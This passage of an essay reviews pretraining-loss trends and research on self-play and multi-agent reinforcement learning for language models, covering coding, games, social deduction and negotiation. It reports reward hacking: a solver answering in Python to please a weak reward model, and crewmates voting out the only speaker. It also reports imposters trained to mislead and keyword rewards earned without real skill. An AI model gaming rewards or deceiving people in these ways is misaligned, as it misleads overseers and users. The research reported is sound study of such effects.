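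| Base model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A model from 2026 | 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | new abilities that he can't yet name |

These differences add up with each token, so going from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about three million times more probable.

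Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began producing "groundbreaking results". He thinks pretraining research could have a similar burst of results as soon as 2027, because people have often gone years without noticing simple ideas in that field. He therefore wants developers to agree on perplexity limits that none will cross until they can monitor their models better. Publishing the figures gave competitors useful information, which is some reason to think OpenAI takes the measure seriously.

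The chart bends sharply in February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a straight line to each side of the bend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window would take around five or six months. But the steep line covers less than ten months of models, so its slope could easily change.

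### What log-perplexity leaves out

The held-out data come from OpenAI's own codebase. Pachocki chose these numbers because his company relies on them most, and he concedes that predicting code is a poor measure of what older models such as GPT-3 could do. It is a worse measure of social skill. Raschka (2026) mentions in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that developers adjust the share of code in the training mix. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its models would predict code better even if they had learned nothing more about conversation.

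Held-out conversations would be a better test, but an average over all tokens would still hide progress in theory of mind. Suppose one token in 500 depends on who knows what, as in the story where John looks for his book. A model that learned to track beliefs might cut its loss on those tokens from 0.69 to 0.05. Its log-perplexity would fall by only 0.0013, less than a hundredth of the gap between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. To see the progress, a developer would need to report the loss on those tokens separately, much as Trott and colleagues did with "box" and "basket".

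The chart itself contains evidence that better prediction explains only part of the models' progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same log-perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, and Pachocki himself says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar scores, although GPT-4.5 had disappointed many users.

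Pachocki can answer that those abilities were latent in the earlier models until RL brought them out. GPT-4.1 did much better at the inspection game once it had to predict its opponent first, which gives this some support. But any ability that appears after RL can be called latent, so this answer can explain almost anything. The pass@k experiments come closest to testing it, and researchers still disagree about them. The answer also doesn't hold for RL in general. AlphaGo Zero had no pretraining, and its random starting weights can hardly have contained a latent ability to play Go.

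Timing is also weak evidence. Mowshowitz asks how much of the link between perplexity and ability exists only because everything improves over time, and the model that solved the maths problems presumably had plenty of RL too. Comparing models from different companies would be more informative. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and it scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If the two models turned out equally capable after similar RL, Pachocki's claim would look much stronger. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers have also objected that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

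The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a new tokenizer divides the same code into 900 tokens instead of 1,000. A model that predicts the code as well as before would score 1.01 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the chart would show less improvement after GPT-4 than there was. This would not explain a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

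Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports this suspicion and doubts it, but he says OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small. The small size matters less for comparing models, since they all predict the same text, than for judging whether that text is typical.

Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of the code is inherently unpredictable. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed nearly half of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.3.

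### Pretraining speeds up again

If the measurements are roughly right, OpenAI, at least, has not moved steadily from pretraining to RL. Apart from GPT-4.5, the models it released from 2023 to late 2025 hardly improved at prediction, while the company greatly increased RL. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) described GPT-5 as an exception that came from scaling post-training on a smaller model. Prediction then improved quickly in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term investment in research and computing.

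Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". That fits OpenAI's chart up to that date, but the slowdown poorly predicted the following year. Their deeper claim, that human data sets a ceiling, could still be true. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its 2026 models' pretraining data, and developers now mix a lot of machine-written text into pretraining, including solutions that other models found through RL. A lower loss therefore doesn't have to come from imitating more people.

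It also doesn't mean that RL's share of compute has fallen. Better algorithms can lower the loss without extra compute, so Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP. RL may also have become more productive, as it did for the better-pretrained models in the chess experiments. That would give a developer good reason to put more compute into both pretraining and RL.

The two kinds of training are also starting to improve each other. Pachocki says AI systems have already made meaningful contributions to designing OpenAI's most recent models, though he credits automation with only a small part of the 2026 gains. If the burst of pretraining research he describes happens, models that learned to reason through RL would have helped improve learning by prediction. The RL share would then be an even poorer guide to where a model's abilities came from.

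## 2024 to 2026: language models trained by self-play

Ineffable Intelligence plans to skip pretraining, but researchers who apply self-play to language models have kept it. They start with a model trained on human text and test how far it can improve with few or no further human examples. Some researchers have the model write problems for a copy of itself to solve. Others have copies play games against each other, which gives each copy some reason to consider the other's information and goals.

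### Problems that a computer can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen models on coding exercises that the models wrote themselves. The same model writes and solves the exercises. To create one, it writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. To solve one, it fills in a missing part, which may be the output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself. Running the code also checks the answers, so nobody has to write an answer key.

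The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The setter's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{set}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues write that this pays most for problems of moderate difficulty. At first sight it doesn't, because the setter earns 0.875 if the solver succeeds once in eight attempts and only 0.5 if it succeeds four times. But a very hard problem will often defeat all eight attempts and earn nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$ and it makes $n$ attempts, the setter's average reward is

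$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

If the solver gets eight attempts, this is highest when $p$ is about 26%. With 64 attempts, the best $p$ falls to about 6%, so the ideal problem is harder. The setter therefore learns to write problems that are hard but solvable.

Very easy and very hard problems are useless for training because the model's attempts usually all succeed or all fail, leaving no difference to learn from. Eight attempts at a problem with a 50% success rate give mixed results more than 99% of the time, while at 12.5% they all fail about a third of the time. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested a version that rewarded the problem-setter most for a success rate of exactly one half. Final accuracy fell by 2%. The change may have made so little difference because the original reward already favoured problems of fairly similar difficulty.

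The coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points in code and maths. Two 7-billion-parameter models improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points in maths, although all the exercises were in code. The "zero" in the name refers only to the RL stage, and earlier training clearly affected the results. The coding version of the 7-billion-parameter model started 3.6 points behind the general version in maths and finished 0.7 points ahead.

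None of this requires theory of mind. A program's output doesn't depend on who wrote it or why, so the solver can ignore the setter.

### Problems without a reliable check

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried the same arrangement with open-ended requests. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion parameters. The setter writes a request, the solver writes several answers, and a reward model scores them. The solver tries to raise the average score and the setter tries to lower it, which makes the game zero-sum.

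Unlike *Absolute Zero*'s setter, this one loses no reward by setting impossible tasks. After 500 rounds of training, it asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it asked for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank. The solver said this might be impossible but offered a design anyway, based on the claim that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is about 11 times. A reward model that judges whether an answer looks helpful can easily miss such a mistake.

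In some runs the game degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one weak reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code was useless. To prevent this, they had a frozen copy of the original model grade each exchange on seven criteria, including whether the request was clear and whether the user would probably like the answer. They added this grade to both players' rewards, so the game was no longer zero-sum.

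GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original's. The trained model won 40.6% of the time, versus 40.9% for ordinary RL on an existing set of instructions. Two copies of the original would each win about a third, with the rest tied. Self-play after ordinary RL raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%. On a set of conversational requests, it rose much more, from 28.7% to 46.3%, but performance fell on another set of typical chatbot questions. Kuba and colleagues suspect that the setter's structured requests biased the training.

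### Exercises that respond

By August 2026 some of the SPIRAL team had extended the method from single questions to whole environments. In the system that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, describe, the setter writes a small interactive game in Python, with its own rules and scoring, and the solver plays it over several turns. The setter also writes a hint. Its reward is roughly

$$0.4\,\frac{\max(0,\ \bar r_{\text{hint}} - \bar r_{\text{no hint}})}{c} + 0.6\,d(w)$$

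where $\bar r_{\text{hint}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{no hint}}$ are the solver's average scores with and without the hint, and $c$ is a fixed scale. The function $d(w)$ pays in full when the solver's win rate $w$ is between 40% and 60%, and less outside that range.

The hint helps distinguish hard problems from random ones. A solver guessing coin tosses wins half the time and learns nothing, but no fair hint could help it, so the first term is zero. The setter could cheat by inventing an arbitrary rule and revealing it only in the hint. The second term reduces the reward for this, because the solver also has to win about half its games without the hint.

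Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The largest uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. These are its average scores on eight tests of maths, science, code and puzzles:

| Training of the 30-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 50.2 |
| RL on a fixed set of games the original model wrote | 51.4 |
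| RL on RLVE, a fixed set of hand-built environments | 53.0 |
| RL on a fixed set of games GPT-5.5 wrote | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without human documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without a memory of past games | 53.2 |
| SPADE without memory or training of the setter | 40.5 |

Each version's score in the ablations comes from the checkpoint that did best on the tests in the table, which inflates it. Still, SPADE's lead over the fixed sets suggests that adapting the exercises to the solver helps. Most of the improvement was in puzzles. The maths puzzle score rose from 45.0 to 63.3, while scores on two recent AIME competitions rose by only about one point.

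The method is meant to keep a model improving after human data runs out, but it still needed human writing to keep its exercises varied. In each round the setter reads passages from 15,000 pages of maths and science and builds games from them. Without these documents, it once wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row.

A separate version trained the solver to carry out a series of user instructions with simulated software tools. The 30-billion-parameter model improved by 13.9 points on a test with similar multi-step tasks, but by only 3.6 on τ²-bench, where the agent deals with a simulated customer. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely each test resembles the training environments. The instructions in those environments were fixed, so the solver got little practice with a customer who might misunderstand or change their mind.

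### Adversarial Taboo and SPIRAL

An early experiment in which a model played against copies of itself used a game much closer to conversation. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get a defender to say it without realizing it, while the defender tries to guess the word from the attacker's messages. If the word is "brakes", the attacker might complain about a steep hill on the way home, but too obvious a hint would let the defender guess the word. Training by self-play on this game, a method called SPAG, raised the model's scores on a range of reasoning tests. Those tests didn't measure whether it got better at misleading anyone. The model also first learned the game by imitating GPT-4's play, as Kuba and colleagues point out.

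SPIRAL, from June 2025, uses noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. In Kuhn poker, two players each get one card from a deck of three and can bet, call or fold. In the negotiation, players trade resources that they value differently. Every game, including the negotiation, ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so a trade that leaves both players richer brings only the one who gains more closer to winning.

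SPIRAL uses a separate baseline for each role, which changes how much the model learns from each win. Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses wins 70% of games and loses the rest, for an average score of 0.4. The second player's average is then −0.4. A single average over both roles is always zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and a win counts as 1 for either player. Subtracting each role's own average makes a win count as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, so the model learns more from the harder win.

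On average the updates point in the same direction with or without these baselines, but they are much noisier without them. When Liu and colleagues removed the baselines, the updates became erratic and then shrank to almost nothing. The model stopped writing out its reasoning somewhere between 100 and 200 training steps, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%. Noise explains why training went wrong better than it explains why the model stopped writing out its reasoning. Perhaps a model that has stopped has trouble starting again, because when it writes only its move, there is no reasoning for a win to reinforce.

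Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with imitation of games played by an expert, the larger model Qwen3-32B. The imitators learned from 25,000 records of its winning play. The table gives average scores on eight tests, six of them in maths.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
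| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The 4-billion-parameter model went from 9.6% to 19.7% on AIME 2024 and from 42.4% to 61.6% on the easier AMC competition, although its self-play training included no maths problems. On average, self-play beat imitation for every model, though Llama did better on two of the maths tests after imitation. The two models that had already had substantial further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

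### Reading an opponent or calculating

A player can get most of Kuhn poker right by arithmetic, even though the game sounds like practice in reading people. The cards are a jack, a queen and a king, and each player starts by putting in one chip. A player facing a bet with the jack loses one chip by folding and two by calling, so it should fold. Arithmetic also gives a correct rate for bluffing. If the first player doesn't bet, the second should always bet with a king and bluff with a jack one time in three. When the first player holds the queen, one bet in four is then a bluff, so calling does no better on average than folding. The second player can work this out without knowing anything about the opponent, which is the equilibrium argument again.

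To find the source of the maths gains, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, their model split a problem into cases in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions, and calculated expected value in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The third category, "pattern recognition", covers different skills in the two settings. Their poker example is a player who notices that the opponent has had the king twice and may bet aggressively, which takes a little opponent modelling. Their maths example is noticing that three consecutive integers add up to a multiple of three, which has nothing to do with minds. The rise in this category therefore can't show that skill in reading opponents transferred.

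Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 43.4, compared with 44.5 for training on all three games. Kuhn poker has only three cards and a few bets, but it was evidently enough to produce most of the improvement. The skill that transferred must therefore be quite general, and it is more likely to be careful calculation than insight into other players.

One test, the game Truth and Deception, did require one player to try to convince the other of a false statement. The base model won 49.6% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the version trained on all three games won 84.0%. But a version trained only on noughts and crosses won 79.9%, although that game involves neither talk nor hidden information. The version trained only on the negotiation game won 82.8%, which suggests that practice against opponents who hide things added little. When the versions trained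 on single games played each other at Truth and Deception, the one trained on negotiation did have a modest advantage, winning 55.8% of games.

The negotiation results are less encouraging. Self-play on all three games raised the Qwen base model's win rate against Gemini from 15.6% to 33.2%, but Qwen's ordinary instruction-tuned version won 46.2%.

### More games

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a wider range of games would help. The researchers had a language model write new games inside fixed templates, which handle the rewards and hidden information so that faulty code can't reward both players for winning. A model from a different family then wrote its own version of each game from the description, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions gave different results. When they planted faults in existing games, this comparison was the only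 test that caught code with the winner and loser reversed.

The final collection contains 26 of the 80 games the model proposed, plus SPIRAL's three. All of them involve placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden information or trading resources, so the collection is broader than SPIRAL's but not much more social.

Most versions of a game come up only a few times in training, too few for SPIRAL's running averages to work well. Li and colleagues therefore use the baseline

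$$b = \frac{K\,\bar y + \kappa\, m}{K + \kappa}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average of $K$ other results from the same game and role in the current batch, and $m$ is a prediction from the game's rules and size, fitted to earlier batches. $\kappa$ is 4, so when the model plays a game five times, $K$ is also 4 and $\bar y$ and $m$ have equal weight. If the other four results average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3.

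Before self-play, the models learned to imitate Qwen3-32B playing the games. Their average scores on 13 reasoning tests show how much each stage added:

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points, and imitating a stronger model added the rest. With SPIRAL's baseline on the same games, the first model gained only 0.2 points from self-play, and two of the others got slightly worse.

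A wider variety of games helped at the imitation stage. With the amount of play held fixed, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.1 after imitating play from four families of games and 63.5 after imitating play from 23. Self-play helped most with logical reasoning, where the score rose by 6.5 points. The nearest thing to a social test was Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver works out who is telling the truth from statements such as "Ann says Bob lies".

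### Whether any reinforcement learning would do

Some of SPIRAL's improvement probably came from teaching a base model to give usable answers. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse against Gemini than a program choosing random moves, both at noughts and crosses and at Kuhn poker. It won 0.2% of games at Pig, a dice game. After training on noughts and crosses alone, it won 97.6% of Pig games, the same as Qwen's ordinary instruction-tuned version. This gain more likely came from learning to follow instructions and make legal moves than from learning about dice.

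Liu and colleagues knew of a related objection, made by Rulin Shao and colleagues in 2025, that even spurious rewards could raise scores by making some of a base model's existing habits more common. Training collapsed when SPIRAL's model played against random moves, and fixed opponents produced smaller gains. These results are good evidence against the idea that any reward would have worked. But both controls use games, so a run of the same size on simple arithmetic, or with a reward just for clear reasoning and a readable answer, would test much more directly whether the contest mattered.

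GameSmith has controls of this kind, but only for imitation. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.8 after imitating the teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, compared with 62.5 after imitating the teacher's play in games. So about nine-tenths of the improvement didn't depend on games. For Mistral's model, ordinary problems were clearly better. In another control, the model imitated the teacher's moves without the reasoning, and its score fell to 28.8. This shows the reasoning was essential, but the control doesn't isolate the effect of learning the answer format, because it also trained the model to answer without reasoning first.

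SPADE provides the best evidence that one kind of RL can beat another on these tests. It raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions by 8.1 points, while RL on fixed sets of environments raised it by at most 2.8. This result supports adaptive exercises rather than contests between copies. None of these experiments shows that playing against a copy beats a similar amount of ordinary RL on well-chosen problems.

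### Narrower answers and the limits of the base model

A model that practises on its own output tends to become more repetitive. Chae and colleagues measured this in *Absolute Zero* training using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy fell sharply in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It fell less when they stopped training the setter, and the setter's output was always more varied than the solver's. Ordinary RL also lowers entropy, but in self-play the problems can become less varied as well as the answers.

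There is less evidence about drift away from readable language. Kuba and colleagues used a KL penalty partly because a setter could otherwise win with meaningless text. SPIRAL has no such penalty, and the sample reasoning in Liu and colleagues' paper is still ordinary English. But moves in SPIRAL's games have to fit a format that a program can read, and most of the games leave no room for a private code. A long run of open-ended bargaining between copies would be a much harder test, because Lewis and colleagues' negotiators drifted in that setting.

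Chae and colleagues also applied the pass@k test to *Absolute Zero*. Self-play improved results when the model had few tries, but with many tries the original model did better, as Yue and colleagues had found for ordinary RL. The original model's lead was not statistically significant, so self-play may have preserved more of that model's range. Chae and colleagues also argue mathematically that self-play can't reach solutions to which the base model gives zero probability. This is correct but rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. In practice, self-play can learn a rare solution only if it turns up often enough for training to reinforce it. Similarly, SPADE's setter can't write an environment more complex than its base model can express.

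All of these experiments are small. A SPIRAL run with the 4-billion-parameter model used about 200 GPU-hours (eight H100s for about 25 hours), while Khatri and colleagues' largest RL run used 100,000. More compute might produce abilities that these runs were too short to develop, though Liu and colleagues saw the gains begin to level off in long runs.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer trains its main models by self-play. Meta's experiment used a small research model, and GameSmith came partly from a Tencent games studio, but neither paper reports using its method in a released product. DeepSeek's account of R1 describes training with problems whose answers can be checked and with preference rewards, but does not describe contests between copies of the model. The companies with the strongest closed models publish so little about their RL tasks that they could be using self-play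 without outsiders knowing.

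## 2025 to 2026: training models among other agents

Liu and colleagues' SPIRAL improved models' maths by having them play games, but there was little sign that the models learned to read their opponents. Other researchers train models for social skill directly. Many reward a model for working out what other players know, or for changing what those players do, as well as for winning.

### Listening and speaking

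*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used a text version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates and one imposter move around a small grid of rooms. The crewmates try to finish their tasks while the imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, every living player speaks twice and then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing all the tasks or ejecting the imposter. The players were copies of RWKV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that had never been trained on records of people playing this game.

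Before the discussion and after each message, the game asked every living crewmate whom it would vote for. This gave the researchers two extra training signals. The first, for listening, is

$$L = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau)$$

where $q$ is the real imposter and $\tau$ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard. This is the pretraining loss with the imposter's name in place of the next token. The second, for speaking, is a reward for whoever has just spoken:

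$$r = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}, \qquad B = \sum_k \pi^k(q \mid \tau^k)$$

$B$ is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the real imposter. If three crewmates gave the imposter 25%, 30% and 40% before a message and 40%, 50% and 60% after it, the speaker earns 0.55.

The untrained model won less than 20% of games, and so did a version with 7 billion parameters. Plain RL on the game's own rewards did much better, and RL with both extra signals won about twice as often as plain RL. Most of that second improvement came from training on listening, and relatively little came from the speaking reward. Training on listening also had to continue throughout RL, because a model that could already identify imposters soon lost that ability under plain RL and voted for everyone with equal probability.

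The largest social gain in this experiment came from supervised prediction, with competition supplying the situations to predict. Supervised prediction requires someone to reveal the correct answer, as if a bicycle seller learned after each sale the most the buyer would have paid.

Sarkar and colleagues also tested whether the crewmates could cope with better opponents. They trained new imposters with the speaking reward reversed, which rewarded them for misleading the crewmates, then retrained the crewmates against them and repeated the cycle. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. The imposters learned to accuse somebody else, and the crewmates learned to invent evidence against the actual imposter. None of the games included people.

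Two failures matter for doing this at scale. When all the crewmates were trained at once, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out the only player who spoke, the imposter. This won nearly every game at first but would be useless with a crewmate who didn't know the convention. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by freezing one crewmate. They also needed a KL penalty to keep the discussion in English. When the penalty was too weak, the models produced random tokens after a few rounds.

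### Winning as a training signal

It is hard to tell from a win which message helped, especially when several other players also spoke and voted. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on six hidden-role games with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The other players were fixed language models. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 and then fell back to 0.38. In Avalon, where a hidden evil team tries to sabotage missions, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Results were strong only in Secret Hitler, where elections and policies leave a clear public record.

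The Assassin in Avalon was an exception. If the evil team fails to sabotage enough missions, its Assassin can still win by naming the player who is Merlin. A model that always played the Assassin improved steadily, even though its only reward was for winning. Its messages became shorter, and it mostly agreed with everyone until it had to name Merlin. The reward for winning was enough to train this role because winning depended largely on one inference, which was who Merlin was.

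Zhang and colleagues then rewarded social skills more directly. To train social reading, they showed the model part of a game and asked it to identify the players' hidden teams. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, its score for finding the wolves rose from 0.42 to 0.53 when it saw one day of discussion, and from 0.34 to 0.75 when it saw three. Learning only the answer format should have raised both scores about equally, so the model had probably learned to use the additional evidence.

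To train influence, the other players voted on a proposed team, read a message from the trained model, and voted again. The reward depended on whether the group's decision matched the model's goal and on how many votes changed. The success rate rose by 11 to 21 percentage points across five models. Steering votes away from a werewolf was harder to learn, and gains ranged from 2 to 29 points. All the votes came from language models, which may be easier or harder to persuade than people.

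Finally, they trained a model to play every villager in nine-player Werewolf, with rewards for both reading and influence. It played 100 games against each of nine other models, which played the wolves. It won 72% of its games against Kimi K2.5 and between 81% and 96% against the rest, including 94% against Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max.

The villagers' results are striking, but the villagers were all copies of one model and the wolves were not. A villager could therefore do well by suspecting anyone who didn't write like itself, which is a subtler form of the crewmates' silence. The villagers' guesses about who was a wolf were only moderately accurate, so they had no perfect way to do this, but even an imperfect one would help. A better test would put one trained villager among players that aren't copies of it.

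The evidence about people is weak. Raters scored transcripts of complete games without knowing which model had played, and the trained model's average rose from 1.43 to 2.52 out of five. Its score for playing like a human rose from 1.64 to 2.00, which was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say invited people gave all 178 ratings, but they also mention a "scalable evaluator" that seems to be Qwen3.7-Plus, so a model may have supplied many of them. They call one of their published training curves a placeholder, too. I would wait for a corrected version before relying on the ratings.

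### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) moved from games to ordinary conversation. It used SOTOPIA, a collection of role-play scenes in which two characters have private goals, such as a gardener who wants sunlight for her tomatoes and a neighbour who wants to keep her squash. One model played both characters and learned from how each conversation turned out. An earlier method, *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), instead trained models to imitate an expert model's conversations and the best of their own.

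GRPO doesn't suit this arrangement because it compares several attempts at the same task, while a buyer and a seller have different tasks and affect each other's results. Jiang and colleagues therefore used PPO. They divided the credit for the final result among the turns of the conversation, then divided each turn's share among its tokens.

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B, which had already had some supervised training on example conversations. GPT-5 read each finished conversation and scored both characters on seven criteria, including whether they reached their goals, how believable they were and what happened to their relationship. In 100 conversations with the original model, the trained one scored moderately higher on the criteria used in training. It did even better on criteria not used in training, such as empathy and willingness to compromise.

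Jiang and colleagues conclude that competition can teach collaboration, but the judge rewarded a good relationship, which both characters can have at once, so compromise directly increased the reward. GPT-5 supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5 scores highly. Nobody checks whether the trained model keeps its promises, such as when it offers fried chicken tonight and a salad bar tomorrow.

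Their Werewolf experiment had a properly competitive reward. Qwen3-4B played every role, and the winning side earned 1 and the losing side 0, with a reduction for players voted out early. Using the trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves that survived to the end hid their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those voted out. This suggests that concealment helps a werewolf survive, but both figures come from the same trained model, so they don't show that training produced the concealment.

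The model first learned Werewolf by imitating games between human experts. During RL, GPT-5 checked whether each message was natural, reasoned and properly formatted. A message that failed the check got no credit, even if the model's side won. Without these measures, the models repeated the instructions or mixed languages, and training failed.

### Haggling for a measured result

A sale price can be scored without a judge. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe SocialRL, a Microsoft project that trained Qwen3-4B on six kinds of negotiation. They argue that ordinary assistants are too agreeable to represent someone well. Even frontier models give away private information and concede at the first resistance, which Hua and colleagues attribute to training that rewards helpfulness.

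Two of the six tasks come from earlier in this story, Lewis and colleagues' books, hats and balls and He and colleagues' Craigslist listings. For Craigslist, a deal at price $p$ earns

$$r_{\text{seller}} = \frac{p - p_{\min}}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}, \qquad r_{\text{buyer}} = 1 - r_{\text{seller}}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the asking price and $p_{\min}$ is the buyer's target. If the $200 bicycle sells for $185 to a buyer who hoped to pay $140, the seller earns 0.75 and the buyer 0.25. The other tasks have rewards between 0 and 1 too, and all of them come only at the end.

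| Task | Untrained | Trained on this task | Trained on Craigslist | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.564 | 0.665 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.494 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist prices | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.746 |
| Job contracts | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.447 | 0.590 |
| Meeting times | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.266 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace prices | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.491 | 0.985 |

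The trained specialists averaged 0.619, up from 0.389 and close to GPT-4.1's 0.625. GPT-5.5, at 0.708, was still ahead.

The fourth column shows how narrow the skill was. Training on Craigslist haggling nearly tripled the score in the other price task, but lowered scores in the remaining four by an average of 0.017. Training on meeting times roughly halved the Craigslist score, from 0.318 to 0.167. Training on job contracts, which have five issues to trade off, slightly raised scores in four of the other five tasks.

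Hua and colleagues then trained one model on all six tasks in turn. It averaged 0.627 when they ordered the tasks to make use of these effects, about 0.58 in a random order, and 0.562 in a deliberately bad order. In the good order, the score for meeting times rose from 0.621 to 0.758 while the model practised the two division games. Different negotiations evidently share some skills, but a developer can't assume that practice at one will help with another.

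RL alone failed on Craigslist because the untrained model, when playing the buyer, opened below its target price in only 3% of games, which left RL too few low opening offers to reward. The model first needed supervised training on examples, and the trained buyer opened below its target 78% of the time. This is consistent with RL mostly selecting among things a model already does.

Each final evaluation covered ten scenarios and three opponents, too few to represent the range of people who answer a Craigslist ad. A buyer that has learned to open with a low offer could drive people away, as He and colleagues' stubborn bot did.

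Hua and colleagues cite other work that trains negotiators on checkable economic results, but note that most of it covers only one kind of bargaining. Checkable rewards needn't involve money, as *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark of driving situations, shows. A model has to infer from another car's movements whether that car will give way, and the simulator scores what happens. An early version also gave points for words such as "safe" and "yield", but Kumar removed them because a model could earn them without driving well. The best of six existing models succeeded 68% of the time, and nobody has yet reported training a model on the benchmark.

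### Predicting the other player

*EpiAgent* (2026) makes a guess about the opponent an explicit step before each move. Two copies of Qwen2.5-3B bargain over a price or play a longer form of Kuhn poker, and the game secretly gives each a persona, such as a particular bargaining style. Before acting, the model guesses its opponent's persona. The reward for the guess is

$$r = \log p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z, \hat{z})$$

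where $\hat{z}$ is the guess, $z$ is the model's own private information, $h_t$ is the history, $a_t$ is its move and $o_{t+1}$ is what it observes next. Suppose the model guesses that a buyer is stubborn, and under that guess gives a 60% probability to the buyer repeating $140. If the buyer does so, the reward is −0.51. A guess that made the same reply only 10% likely would earn −2.30. (The actual reward also adjusts for the length of the reply.) Unlike the listening loss in Among Us, this needs nobody to reveal the truth.

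Training alternated between improving the guesses and improving the moves. As the second player in bargaining, the full method averaged 0.321, compared with 0.204 when the model still made guesses but had no training in them. In poker the averages were 0.091 and 0.031. The researchers also replaced the trained model's guesses with random ones or with the truth:

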